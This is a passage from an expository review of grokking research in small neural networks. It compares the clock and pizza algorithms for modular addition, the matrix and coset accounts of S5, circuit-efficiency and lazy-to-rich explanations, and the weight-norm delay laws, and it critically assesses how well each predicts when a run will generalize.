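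The Gini coefficient doesn't depend on the key frequencies either, but it rises sharply only during cleanup, when test loss is already dropping. Its level is also hard to interpret without knowing how the network was trained. By the end of training, the coefficient for the embeddings was between 0.55 and 0.80 in the additional networks the group trained with weight decay. In six networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, it was between 0.19 and 0.26, so a warning threshold of 0.5 would have missed all six, although each reached a test accuracy of about 99.6% or more.

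Even with the right frequencies, an observer would still need the critical value, which the researchers admitted they could not supply. Excluded loss levels off when cleanup starts, but someone watching the curve during training can't tell a lasting plateau from a pause until it has continued for a while, and by then the jump may have begun. The curves had much the same shape for all five seeds, and the paper does not test whether an early reading of any measure predicts which network will generalize sooner.

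*Clustering and Alignment* (2024) makes a related criticism. It calls the three phases an insightful but high-level description that doesn't explain the underlying training dynamics. In the sparse parity example, an equation for the growth of the weights gave the remaining time, but restricted loss has no such equation.

The measures are also tied to this task. The group produced grokking in three other settings, including the addition of five-digit numbers from only 700 examples. When given a steady supply of new examples, the five-digit network learned different digits of the answer at different times, so the small bumps in its average loss came from separate sudden changes in the loss on individual digits. Restricted and excluded loss can't be applied to such a network until someone works out how it computes its answers. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took much manual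 effort, and think that larger models will probably require automated methods and measures that don't depend on the task.

### The clock and the pizza

Networks very similar to theirs can add differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, the MIT work mentioned earlier, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. The standard one used the algorithm described above, which they call the clock. The other had its attention fixed at constant proportions, which removes the convenient way to compute products. It also arranged the numbers in circles, but its answers didn't fit the clock algorithm.

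Their explanation is the pizza algorithm. Instead of adding two angles, it takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. The line from the center of the circle through this midpoint points halfway between the two angles, so every pair with the same sum has its midpoint on the same line through the center. The lines for different sums divide the disc into slices. To find the answer, the network only has to determine which slice the midpoint is in, and it can do that with absolute values, which its neurons compute easily. For a candidate answer c, the score is

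|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the center, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are, and the second is the clock's score. On a twelve-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the center. The algorithm therefore cannot distinguish the two pairs, although their sums differ. With a prime such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores. The network compensates by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues reduced it to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, while the standard transformer kept 100% accuracy with three.

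The evidence for a second algorithm is good. In the network with constant attention, the clock's formula explained about 75% of the variation in the logits and the pizza's formula about 99%. The team then trained many networks with attention set at levels between constant and normal. As attention moved toward normal, the algorithm the networks tended to learn changed from pizza to clock at a fairly sharp boundary, which was closer to normal attention for wider networks.

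Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task arranged their numbers in clean circles, and about 6% to 12% of the deeper ones did. The team did not work out what the rest were doing. Most of the networks had weakened attention and the test for a circle was strict, so these shares don't describe ordinary transformers. But someone who changes a network's design can't assume that it will still use the clock.

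If the network uses the pizza instead, restricted loss still falls but misrepresents the circuit. Keeping only the waves in a + b amounts to averaging over a − b. The pizza's extra factor averages 2/π, or about 0.64, so the filtered score is 0.64 · cos(w(a + b − c)), the clock's score on a smaller scale. An observer would correctly conclude that the network is learning to add. But the filtering also removes the pizza's weakness on nearly opposite numbers, so the measure would not show which inputs the real circuit handles least reliably. In a network without circles, a warning triggered by a few frequencies standing out might never occur, even as the network generalizes.

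Whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, a classical method for identifying a number from several partial clues. A group of neurons at one frequency narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and groups at other frequencies narrow it down further. The frequency-14 wave in the earlier table, for example, favors the correct answer and the numbers 8 places on either side. After the numbers are relabeled, neurons from a pizza network look almost the same as simpler ones. This broad description may be enough to judge whether a general solution is on its way, but predicting where the solution will fail requires a more detailed description.

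### Two accounts of the same networks

The dispute about S5, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, is sharper because both sides studied the same kind of network with the same training setup. The task is to predict which single rearrangement gives the same result as two applied in sequence.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the clock algorithm to tasks in which a network combines two elements of a group. A matrix, or square table of numbers, can represent each element, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two elements. In the proposed algorithm, a network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores every candidate c by comparing its matrix with the product. The correct answer gets the highest score. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which is twice the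 clock's formula. A group has several basic sets of matrices, called irreducible representations, which take the place of the key frequencies.

Their evidence resembles the evidence for the clock. Two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the main network's logits. Deleting the part of the neurons' activity that corresponded to the more important representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Replacing the neurons' activity with the matrix entries lowered the loss by 70%. The team redefined restricted and excluded loss for representations, and these measures again showed memorization, circuit formation and cleanup.

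Chughtai and colleagues knew the family of possible circuits but could not predict which ones a network would learn. Across 50 seeds, networks differed in how many representations they learned, which ones, and in what order. The researchers had expected networks to learn the simplest representations, measured by matrix size, but found only a loose tendency to do so. Some runs grokked in two stages because different representations formed at different times, and a warning method designed to detect a single jump would have to account for this. They suggest that the starting weights might be used to predict which representations a network will learn, but they did not test this.

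Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and concluded instead that the neurons sorted rearrangements into sets called cosets. They found no sign that the networks stored or multiplied the matrices, except in the simplest case, where the matrix is a single number, +1 or −1. One coset contains every rearrangement that puts object 1 in position 5. A neuron for this set assigns one number to the first rearrangement and another to the second, and the two cancel exactly when the combined result belongs to the set. If they don't cancel, the network can rule the set out. Together, the sets for all 25 combinations of object and position are enough to identify any of the 120 results.

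Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and tested predictions of their account. If the two numbers must cancel, flipping both signs should leave accuracy intact, while flipping only one should sharply reduce it. Average accuracy was 100% after flipping both and 0% after flipping one. Their account also implies that the networks' neurons lose information, because they output zero whenever their input is negative. Making them output the absolute value instead should therefore help, and it did lower the loss. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement.

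*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* argues that most of the earlier evidence fits both the matrix account and the coset account. The logits follow the matrix formula because counting the cosets that two rearrangements share gives a similar pattern. The ablations don't distinguish the accounts, since both predict that the same weights are essential. The 70% improvement from substituting matrix entries is also weaker evidence than it seems if the networks never multiplied matrices. The coset account has better support because it survived tests that could have distinguished it from the matrix account. The paper asks researchers to treat proposed mechanisms as theories until they have tested them thoroughly. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recent work on interpreting networks also calls for falsifiable and reproducible claims.

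If that account is right, the smooth progress curves for S5 were based on the wrong mechanism, and their shape gave no sign of it. Such a measure can still work if the quantity it tracks happens to grow along with the real circuit, but this isn't guaranteed. Most of the relevant cosets appear in more than one representation, so a measure restricted to one representation could miss part of a working circuit and underestimate progress. Stander and colleagues also found circuits for the same cosets under different representations in different runs. Someone tracking representations would record two different circuits even though the networks behave identically, and might set separate alarm levels for them.

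A better account of the mechanism does not necessarily give an earlier warning. Stander and colleagues measured how much a neuron's activity varies within the cosets of a subgroup, relative to its overall variation. A program can compute this at any point in training by checking all 156 subgroups of S5 for every neuron, so the measure needs no information from the end of the run. In the network they plotted as typical, the median value stayed near 1 for most of training and dropped almost to zero only as test loss approached its final low level. One neuron already responded strongly to a single coset at step 100,000, but the measure was still at 2.96. By step 130,000 it had fallen below 0.00001.

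## Experiments on competing circuits

Reverse engineering showed that a generalizing circuit can grow while test accuracy is still poor. It did not explain why training replaces a memorizing circuit that already gets every training example right, or when it fails to. If researchers understood what causes the replacement, they could predict before training begins whether a network will generalize.

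### Output per unit of weight

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, base their explanation on weight decay. Larger logits for the correct answers keep lowering the loss but usually need larger weights, which weight decay shrinks, so training settles where the two effects balance. If two circuits both give the right training answers, training favors the one that produces larger logits for the same weight norm, which the team calls the more efficient circuit.

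On this account, a network groks when the generalizing circuit is more efficient than the memorizing circuit but slower to form. The memorizing circuit therefore forms first, and training later shifts weight from it to the generalizing circuit.

The team used a simulation with no real network to check that these ingredients are enough. It combines two fixed lookup tables: a generalizing table that is correct on every input, and another that is correct on the training inputs but confidently wrong on the rest. Training changes only how strongly each table contributes. When the generalizing table needed half the weight norm of the other and had a slow start, its contribution began to grow noticeably around step 2,500, and test loss fell late. When both contributions grew at the same speed, test loss fell together with training loss. When the generalizing table needed twice the norm of the other,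 its contribution never grew and test loss stayed high.

### The critical dataset size

Whether the generalizing circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one depends on the amount of training data. The generalizing circuit needs no additional weight when a training pair is added, because it already gives the right answer for that pair. The memorizing circuit needs more weight to store the new pair, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. The two circuits are equally efficient at some size, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size.

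Some invented numbers show how the crossing comes about. Suppose each circuit has to give the correct answer a logit of 15. The generalizing circuit needs a weight norm of 30 to do this, so its squared weights add up to 900. The memorizing circuit needs 0.6 in squared weights for every pair it stores. The two cost the same when

0.6 · D = 900,

which gives a critical dataset size D of 1,500 pairs.

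| Training pairs (invented) | Norm needed to memorize | Logit per unit of norm, memorizing | Logit per unit of norm, generalizing | Circuit that weight decay favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 375 | 15 | 1.0 | 0.5 | memorizing |
| 1,500 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.5 | neither |
| 6,000 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.5 | generalizing |

The strength of the weight decay doesn't appear in the equation. Doubling it doubles the penalty on both circuits and leaves the crossing at 1,500. So stronger weight decay may make a network generalize sooner, but it shouldn't change how much data the network needs to generalize.

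To test the premise, the team trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. To get purely memorizing networks, they gave the training pairs random answers, which left no rule to find. To get purely generalizing networks, they used large training sets and checked that the wave pattern of the addition circuit accounted for over 95% of the size of the logits. With more data, the memorizing networks needed a larger norm to reach a given logit, but the generalizing networks did not. Efficiency varied a lot between seeds, however, and at the extremes a memorizing circuit could be more efficient than a generalizing one. The researchers suspect that some sets of key frequencies are more efficient than others. If so, the critical dataset size differs from run to run and isn't known in advance.

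### Networks that relapse

Suppose someone continues training a network that has already grokked, but on only a small subset of the original data. If the subset is below the critical size, memorizing is more efficient than generalizing, so training should gradually rebuild the memorizing circuit and let the generalizing one decay, even though the network already answers every remaining pair correctly. The team named this relapse ungrokking, and as far as they knew, nobody had reported it before.

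They trained networks on the full addition table of 12,769 pairs until they generalized perfectly, then continued training them on only a fraction of it. One series used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494 pairs, with ten seeds for each. Final test accuracy dropped steeply from near-perfect to near zero as the subsets got smaller, although training accuracy stayed at 100% even on the smallest ones. Changing the strength of weight decay barely affected this curve. They repeated the experiment on nine other tasks. Test accuracy also collapsed on many of them, and on most tasks the position of the drop again didn't depend on weight decay.

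Neural networks often lose an old skill when they train on new material, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Here, the network trained on a smaller amount of the old material, with nothing new added.

This result counts for more than the account's fit to ordinary grokking curves. Anyone who sets out to explain grokking knows what the curves look like and can adjust the explanation until it matches, and several incompatible explanations do match. Ungrokking played no part in shaping this one. The networks could easily have stayed as they were, and then the account would have been in trouble. The claim about weight decay was riskier still, because weight decay is supposed to drive the whole process, and it would be natural to guess that more of it moves the threshold. (For the order of prediction and experiment, readers depend on the team's own description.)

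### Networks that stop halfway

The other new behavior is semi-grokking, a delayed rise to middling test accuracy. It should be possible near the critical size, where the circuits are about equally efficient, but the theory doesn't strictly require it. If a circuit's output grows at least as fast as the square of the scale of its weights, even a slightly more efficient circuit takes over completely. If the output grows more slowly, both circuits survive in a mixture. Varma and colleagues did not know which case applied to real networks, so failing to find semi-grokking would not have counted against the theory, and finding it supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does.

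Semi-grokking was also hard to find. Waiting times get extremely long near the critical training-set size, so the team trained somewhat above their estimate of that size and relied on chance differences between seeds to produce a few runs with evenly matched circuits. They used 20 training-set sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, with ten seeds for each. Of these 200 runs, at least six showed clear semi-grokking at the end, including one that finished at 83% test accuracy.

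Many other runs plateaued at partial test accuracy only temporarily. In a run with 1,532 pairs, which the researchers describe as cherry-picked, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million steps and stayed there for another 10 million. Then the weight norm dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 100%. The researchers guess that training had produced a more efficient version of the generalizing circuit. No one could have told from the accuracy at step 15 million whether the run was finished.

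The critical size also depends on a network's history. A fresh network trained on about 2,000 pairs ended at roughly 70% accuracy, but networks that had already generalized fell to that level only when the team cut their data to between 800 and 1,000 pairs. So a network can need more than twice as much data to learn a general rule as to keep it. Varma and colleagues call the critical size an oversimplified concept, but it still supports rough predictions. With 400 pairs a network will almost certainly memorize, and with 4,000 it will probably grok. Between those sizes, the outcome depends on the seed and on where training started.

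The account also suggests tracking the relative strength of the two circuits during a run. The team estimated the generalizing circuit's contribution to the logits by adding up the wave patterns at all 56 frequencies, and counted the rest as memorization. Unlike restricted loss, this estimate doesn't require knowing the finished network's key frequencies. In one randomly picked run, training accuracy was perfect by step 200, the generalizing part overtook the memorizing part by about step 1,500, and test loss began to fall around step 3,500. A lead time of about 2,000 steps would be useful, but this is a single run, and the researchers warn that the estimate credits the generalizing circuit with some of the memorized output.

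### Grokking without weight decay

Efficiency alone does not readily explain why the OpenAI network that learned division grokked without weight decay. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They speculate that gradient descent itself tends to favor generalizing circuits and that weight decay adds to this tendency, which would explain why grokking without weight decay is possible but slower.

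Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose a different cause. A network whose weights have moved only a little behaves approximately like

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + s(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

Here w₀ is the starting weights, and s(w₀, x) lists how strongly the output for input x responds to each of them. In lazy training, these responses act as fixed features of the input and training only sets how much each one contributes, while in rich training the features change too. On this account, a grokking network first fits its training examples with a mixture of its random initial features, which works badly on new inputs, and only later learns features that suit the task.

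The team's main example is a network that has to learn half the square of a weighted sum of its D inputs. The network needs a number of examples proportional to D² if its features stay fixed, but a number proportional to D can be enough if it learns features. Grokking can occur between these two amounts. With 50 examples the network failed to generalize, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 its training and test loss fell together. The researchers used plain gradient descent without weight decay, and the weight norm rose during training.

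They could also adjust the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant. A large constant lets tiny changes in the weights fit the training data, so the features hardly change at first. A larger constant lengthened the delay and a small one removed it. This worked on images of handwritten digits and on the modular addition transformer from the previous section, without changing the starting weight norm. *Position* (2025) therefore describes grokking as a special case of bad initialization, which rescaling can fix.

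Whether a network groks also depends on how well its initial features suit the task. Kumar and colleagues ranked the patterns that an untrained network's features can represent, from easiest to hardest, and used one pattern at a time as the labels. The network generalized at once on the easiest pattern, grokked on the 70th, and never generalized on the 100th. Researchers can compute this match before training, but the calculation uses the test labels.

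### Where the two accounts conflict

Varma and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues agree that a network quickly reaches a solution that generalizes poorly and slowly reaches a better one, but they disagree about why it leaves the first. Varma and colleagues argue that it switches because the better solution achieves the same loss with a smaller weight norm. Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 without weight decay, and its weight norm increased while it grokked, so a falling norm can't be the general cause. They think large starting weights were associated with grokking in earlier experiments because such weights make training lazy, meaning that the network fits the data while its internal features barely change.

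This is a good counterexample to efficiency as a universal explanation. It counts much less against the ungrokking results, which all come from networks trained with weight decay. The rival account also doesn't obviously predict ungrokking, since something would have to cause a network that has already learned good features to lose them when examples are removed.

Kumar and colleagues found that the modular addition transformer, which uses weight decay, departed from the lazy approximation early in training and still grokked. They conclude that the shift from lazy to rich training is sufficient for delayed generalization but not necessary.

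The two causes may act together. In the same transformer, raising weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and raising the output constant from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back. This is expected if weight decay pushes a network out of lazy training. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) develops this combination mathematically, with a fast phase that ends at the lazy solution and a slow phase that leads to the rich one. Weight decay can trigger or speed up the change, which tends to be later and less sharp without it.

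### Supplying part of the structure

If the delay is the time a network needs to build the right internal structure, giving it some of that structure should shorten the delay. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026) tested this on addition modulo 97, training on 30% of the addition table for up to 50,000 steps. Howe, who also wrote the forecasting preprint discussed earlier, added a term to the loss that pulls together the network's internal representations of number pairs in the same group and pushes apart those of pairs in different groups. The experiments varied how the pairs were grouped.

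| Training pairs grouped by | Runs that generalized | Fastest run (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| No grouping term | 10 of 10 | 5,500 |
| Same a + b (the correct answer) | 22 of 30 | 2,000 |
| Same a − b | 14 of 15 | 12,950 |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 | none |

A network needs the same waves to represent a − b as a + b and only has to combine them differently. With random groups, it can only memorize. The difference between 22 of 30 and 0 of 20 is far too large to be chance, and since the added term had the same form and strength in both cases, the content of the groups must explain it.

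The evidence for faster grokking is more mixed. Even with the correct groups, networks generalized less reliably than in ordinary training. At the highest strength, six of ten runs were faster than the ordinary run with the same seed, two were slower and two did not generalize in time. At lower strengths, the typical run was slower than its ordinary counterpart. Howe attributes the stalled runs to a side effect of the added term, which more than doubled the weight norm. When the norm was held at 45, all ten runs generalized, at a median of 8.6 times the ordinary speed. However, in a companion preprint, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026), Howe found that ordinary training with the norm held near that value was just as fast. This speedup therefore came from holding the norm, which is consistent with the delay laws that relate waiting time to the norm.

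The companion preprint also tested Howe's prediction, from the first preprint, that grouping pairs by the rough size of a and b would block generalization as random groups do. This grouping is a learnable pattern, but waves can't express it. Only 1 of 15 runs generalized. The first preprint already reports this result in its discussion, although its list of limitations still describes the experiment as future work. Several of the failed runs had reached substantial test accuracy by the end, so the grouping probably delayed generalization more than it prevented it.

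A much weaker hint worked better than the full answer. When the only groups were pairs and their reversals, such as (3, 8) and (8, 3), all 15 runs generalized, at a median of 2.7 times the ordinary speed. This hint uses no sums, only the fact that order doesn't matter in addition. The correct groups also gave a 2.7-fold speedup in all ten runs when Howe applied them for the first 2,000 steps and then removed them. Applying them from step 2,000 to 4,000 gave a 2.1-fold speedup. These are small samples from a single author, nearly all on one task and one type of network, so the differences between speedups are less reliable than the all-or-nothing contrasts.

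### Predicting conditions but not dates

Experiments of this kind make it possible to predict, before a run starts and without looking inside the network, whether certain conditions will help or hinder generalization. A network that has generalized will go back to memorizing if its training set becomes small enough. Scaling up the network's output will delay generalization, and forcing the network to represent random groups will probably keep it from generalizing within the usual number of steps.

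None of this work predicts the training step at which a particular run will suddenly generalize. Kumar and colleagues offer no formula for the training time or the amount of data required. Varma and colleagues say it is still unknown why the delay before generalization grows so quickly as the dataset shrinks, why generalizing circuits form slowly, and how the initial weights determine which circuit a network learns.

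Howe's internal measurements come closer to a signal for individual runs. In all 51 runs that generalized, either the representations of pairs with equal sums had begun to cluster or the embeddings had concentrated on a few frequencies before test accuracy reached 95%. But this rule would also have given a false alarm on at least one run that stalled. That run's frequency concentration was 0.54, above the threshold of 0.45, but its test accuracy was only 28% when training ended at step 50,000. Barez and colleagues find the same weakness across the field, where nearly all the evidence for internal warning signs comes from analyzing finished runs.

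Even with the same settings, Howe's ten ordinary runs differed widely in timing. The fastest generalized at step 5,500, and the median was 19,950.

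## Experiments on weight norm and the length of the delay

Holding the weight norm at 45 made Howe's networks generalize more than eight times as fast, which suggests that the norm strongly affects how long a network takes to generalize. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) had already proposed that grokking happens because a network memorizes with weights that are too large and generalizes only after weight decay has shrunk them. The paper was peer-reviewed and appeared at ICLR in 2023.

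If this is right, forecasting could be much easier with the weight norm than with the circuit measures. Anyone can compute the norm at every step without knowing the task or the circuit, and weight decay shrinks it at a known rate.

### Waiting for the weights to shrink

Liu and colleagues trained networks with the weight norm fixed at various values and recorded their training and test loss. Training loss was high at small norms and close to zero above a certain norm, so its graph looks like an L. Test loss was lowest near that norm and higher on either side, so its graph looks like a U. A network with a larger norm can therefore fit its training data and still do badly on new inputs. Once training loss is close to zero, so is its gradient, and almost all further change in the weights comes from weight decay.

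If weight decay shrinks every weight by a fraction γ per step, a norm that starts at w₀ is about w₀ · e^(−γt) after t steps. The time it takes to reach the favorable norm w_c is then

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / γ.

With γ = 0.001, a network that starts at twice the favorable norm needs about 693 steps. Halving the weight decay doubles the wait.

The team tested this on a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 113. The time to generalize was inversely proportional to the weight decay over roughly a hundredfold range, although some seeds consistently took longer than others. When they started the network at 0.8 times its usual norm and held it there, training and test accuracy rose together and the delay almost disappeared.

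They also produced grokking on ordinary data by using small training sets and enlarging the initial weights. With initial weights six times the standard size, a network that classified movie reviews fitted 1,000 examples within about 100 steps but began to generalize only around step 1,000, though the jump was less sharp than in arithmetic. With standard weights, it generalized early. The method also worked on handwritten digits and on predicting a property of molecules. These experiments don't show that the norm itself causes the delay, because enlarging the initial weights also makes training lazy, which is Kumar and colleagues' explanation for it. The molecule network also had no weight decay, so something else must have moved it toward a better solution.

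### The delay law

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) turned this account into a theorem in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* and tested it on 293 training runs. Their March 2026 preprint lists no conference or journal. Varma and colleagues had explained why weight decay favors the generalizing circuit, and the new law concerns how long the switch to that circuit takes.

The law uses the squared norm, V. Let V_mem be its value when the network has memorized the training data and V_post its value after grokking. If V shrinks by a fraction γ per step, then after t steps it is about V_mem · e^(−γt). Setting this equal to V_post and solving for t gives

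delay ≈ (1/γ) · ln(V_mem/V_post).

The preprint mostly takes γ to be the learning rate times the weight decay, which is 0.001 in the main experiments. In its tests of different table sizes, the ratio of V_mem to V_post ranged from 7.5 to 28.5. The logarithms of these two ratios are about 2.01 and 3.35, so the law predicts delays of about 2,000 and 3,350 steps. The measured delays averaged 585 and 2,086 steps.

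Part of the mismatch comes from the choice of γ. Weight decay multiplies each weight by 0.999 at every step, which shrinks the squared weights, and therefore V, by about 0.2%. The right value of γ for weight decay alone is therefore 0.002. An appendix to the preprint uses this rate. The predictions in the preprint's results appear to use it too, although their caption gives a slower rate fitted to the runs. With γ = 0.002, the law is the same as the formula in *Omnigrok*, because squaring the norm doubles both the logarithm and the rate. The preprint adds the mathematical bounds and the tests.

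| Modulus | V_mem/V_post | Predicted delay, γ = 0.001 | Predicted delay, γ = 0.002 | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 28.5 | 3,350 | 1,680 | 2,086 |
| 67 | 24.8 | 3,210 | 1,610 | 1,715 |
| 89 | 16.8 | 2,820 | 1,410 | 1,328 |
| 97 | 14.0 | 2,640 | 1,320 | 950 |
| 101 | 14.1 | 2,650 | 1,320 | 942 |
| 113 | 9.3 | 2,230 | 1,120 | 671 |
| 127 | 7.5 | 2,010 | 1,010 | 585 |

Each row averages seven runs of a one-layer transformer trained on half of the addition table. The delay grows with the ratio, and the correlation between predicted and measured delays across the 49 runs was 0.91. But a high correlation doesn't show that the delay is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio, as the law requires. From the bottom row to the top, the logarithm grows by a factor of 1.7 and the measured delay by a factor of 3.6. A straight line through the seven averages reaches zero delay at a ratio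 of about 5, where the law with γ = 0.002 predicts about 800 steps.

The other tests have a similar problem. Truong and colleagues report that the time to generalize was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and that a straight line explained 92% of the variation. But when they cut the learning rate by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001, the average time rose by a factor of nearly 120, from 840 steps to about 100,000. Their fitted line gives about minus 5,400 steps at the highest learning rate. Lowering the weight decay from 1 to 0.1 raised the time about sixfold, while the law predicts that the delay would grow about 8.5-fold after allowing for the different norms.

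Modular multiplication is another hard case for the law. All 20 multiplication networks grokked, but at modulus 97 their average delay was 3,320 steps, about 3.5 times the delay for addition. The preprint attributes this to larger norms after memorization. But the logarithm of the norm ratio was only about 21% larger than for addition, and the norm shrank slightly faster, so the law leaves most of the extra delay unexplained.

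The theorem establishes how long the norm takes to shrink under certain conditions. It assumes that generalization arrives when the norm reaches V_post, and this assumption most needs testing. A small norm is not enough for a network to generalize. At a weight decay of 5, ten networks ended with an average V of 232, below the 266 of the successful networks at a weight decay of 1, yet none of the ten grokked. Weight decay had kept them from memorizing the training data.

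### The predictor and its inputs

An observer can't measure V_post before grokking, so Truong and colleagues propose estimating the delay shortly after memorization from three inputs. The first is V_mem, measured when training accuracy reaches 99%. The other two are the shrinkage rate and the floor, which come from fitting an exponential decay toward a constant floor to the values of V over the next 100 steps. The floor replaces V_post in the estimate.

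With this approach, all three inputs are available about 100 steps after memorization. In the ten original runs at modulus 97, the delay averaged 1,000 steps, so a forecast would have come roughly 900 steps before the jump. Truong and colleagues report a mean error of 34.6% across 60 runs, which differed only in their seeds and, for 50 of them, in a small change to the input format. The predicted delay was too long in 57 runs and within a factor of two of the actual delay in all 60.

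This figure probably doesn't measure the error of an early forecast, though. The preprint lists results for each of the ten original runs, and their errors average 31%, which matches the range it quotes for a ten-run estimate. For those runs, the team fitted the curve to the norm over the whole period from memorization to grokking. Estimating the floor from the first 100 steps is much harder. With the preprint's typical values, V falls from about 3,900 to 3,430 in that time, and a forecaster has to infer from this small drop that V will settle near 300.

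Even with the later data, the predictor did worse than a simple guess. Guessing a delay of 1,000 steps for each of the ten runs would have given an average error of 12%. That guess requires previous runs with the same settings, whereas the formula is meant for new settings too. But the formula also did not predict which runs would take longer, since the correlation between its ten predictions and the measured delays is about 0.02. Truong and colleagues cite one of these runs as support for the law because it had an unusually small V_mem and a short predicted delay of 988 steps, but its actual delay was 1,000 steps, exactly the average.

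A simpler rule would predict generalization when the weight norm falls to a fixed threshold. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports that 14 of 20 sampled runs had a real delay, and in all 14 the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization. The paper conjectures that generalization comes when the norm has fallen to between 0.3 and 0.5 times its value at memorization. If weight decay shrinks the norm by 0.1% per step, it would reach 0.5 times that value after about 690 steps and 0.3 times after about 1,200, so even a correct rule would only narrow the time of generalization to a window of about 500 steps.

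### Holding the norm in place

Recording the norm during ordinary training can't show whether it controls the delay, because many other things change too. Truong, Doan and colleagues therefore manipulated the norm directly in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (June 2026). Three of the paper's four authors also wrote the March preprint, and neither paper lists a conference or journal.

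The experiments began with ordinary runs of a small two-layer network on modular addition. The weight norm peaked around step 340 and then fell under weight decay. At modulus 59, the norm was always close to 55 when test accuracy reached 90%, the criterion for grokking. This value stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the training set grew from 30% to 65% of the addition table. Changing the learning rate tenfold hardly affected it either, although the time to generalize changed sevenfold. But the value depended on weight decay and the modulus, so an observer would have to measure it again for each combination of the two.

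The main experiment tested whether a network has to reach this norm. After memorization but before grokking, the team began rescaling all the weights by a common factor after every step to hold the total norm at 0.85, 1.00, 1.15 or 1.30 times the usual norm at grokking. For a given seed, all runs had the same starting weights and training examples, so the team could attribute differences in timing to the intervention. They trained 16 seeds for up to 30,000 steps at each combination of the four norm levels and four learning rates.

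| Norm held at | Learning rate 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 × usual (46.4) | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 |
| 1.00 × usual (54.6) | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 × usual (62.8) | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 × usual (71.0) | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 |

The entries are median times to grokking, in steps. The networks generalized at every norm level, so they don't need to reach the usual norm first. But at the lowest learning rate, raising the held norm from 0.85 to 1.30 times its usual value made the median time to grokking almost 19 times longer.

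These results are strong evidence that the norm affects timing, but they also undermine the simplest interpretation of the delay law, that the delay is just the time the norm takes to shrink to a threshold. If that were true, a network whose norm is held at 71 would never generalize. Truong and colleagues present the two preprints as complementary, since one describes training with a norm that is free to shrink and the other describes training with a norm that isn't. They now interpret the usual norm at grokking as the level it happens to have reached by then in training.

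In these runs, the weight norm stayed flat for thousands of steps before the jump in generalization. Something else was improving during that time, presumably the relative sizes of the weights, which the total norm doesn't measure.

### The exponential fit and its limits

Truong and colleagues found that the time to grokking grew exponentially with the held norm:

T ≈ C · e^(αρ),

where ρ is the held norm divided by the usual one and C is a constant. In a finer series at modulus 59, with ten levels of ρ, they estimated α at 7.64. At that value, the time doubles whenever ρ rises by about 0.09. Holding the norm 9% higher therefore costs about as much time as the network would otherwise have needed in total.

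The formula works only within a fairly narrow range of norms. It fit very well from ρ = 0.85 to 1.25, but at 1.30 the networks needed only 0.69 times as long as it predicted. The shortfall was larger at modulus 41, where the networks needed about 39,000 steps at ρ = 1.30 instead of the predicted 100,000 or so. At modulus 31, networks held at 0.85 times the usual norm memorized but did not grok within the limit, possibly because the rule needs a certain minimum norm.

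Separate fits for four larger moduli, from 41 to 71, gave α between 7.1 and 7.9, and a shared value of about 7.5 fit nearly as well. α may vary more with the learning rate. The medians in the table above imply an α of about 7.3 at the lowest learning rate and 8.7 to 9.0 at the other three, although the preprint gives about 7.4 for all four. Nobody has derived α from theory, so an observer needs earlier runs to estimate both α and C.

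### Runs that stop too soon

In an earlier version of the experiment, the team stopped training at 20,000 steps and mistakenly concluded that a high norm prevented grokking. At the lowest learning rate, the median time at ρ = 1.00 was 4,077 steps, about a fifth of that limit. But if the time doubles with every increase of 0.09 in ρ, a norm about 21% above the usual one is enough to push a typical run past 20,000 steps. In the longer runs, the median at ρ = 1.30 was 27,925 steps. An observer who stopped at 20,000 would have seen networks with perfect training accuracy and no sign that they were about to generalize.

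Truong and colleagues state that none of the networks held at ρ = 1.30 grokked before step 20,000. This can't be true at the two highest learning rates, where the medians were 19,501 and 16,893, but it fits the results at the lowest one.

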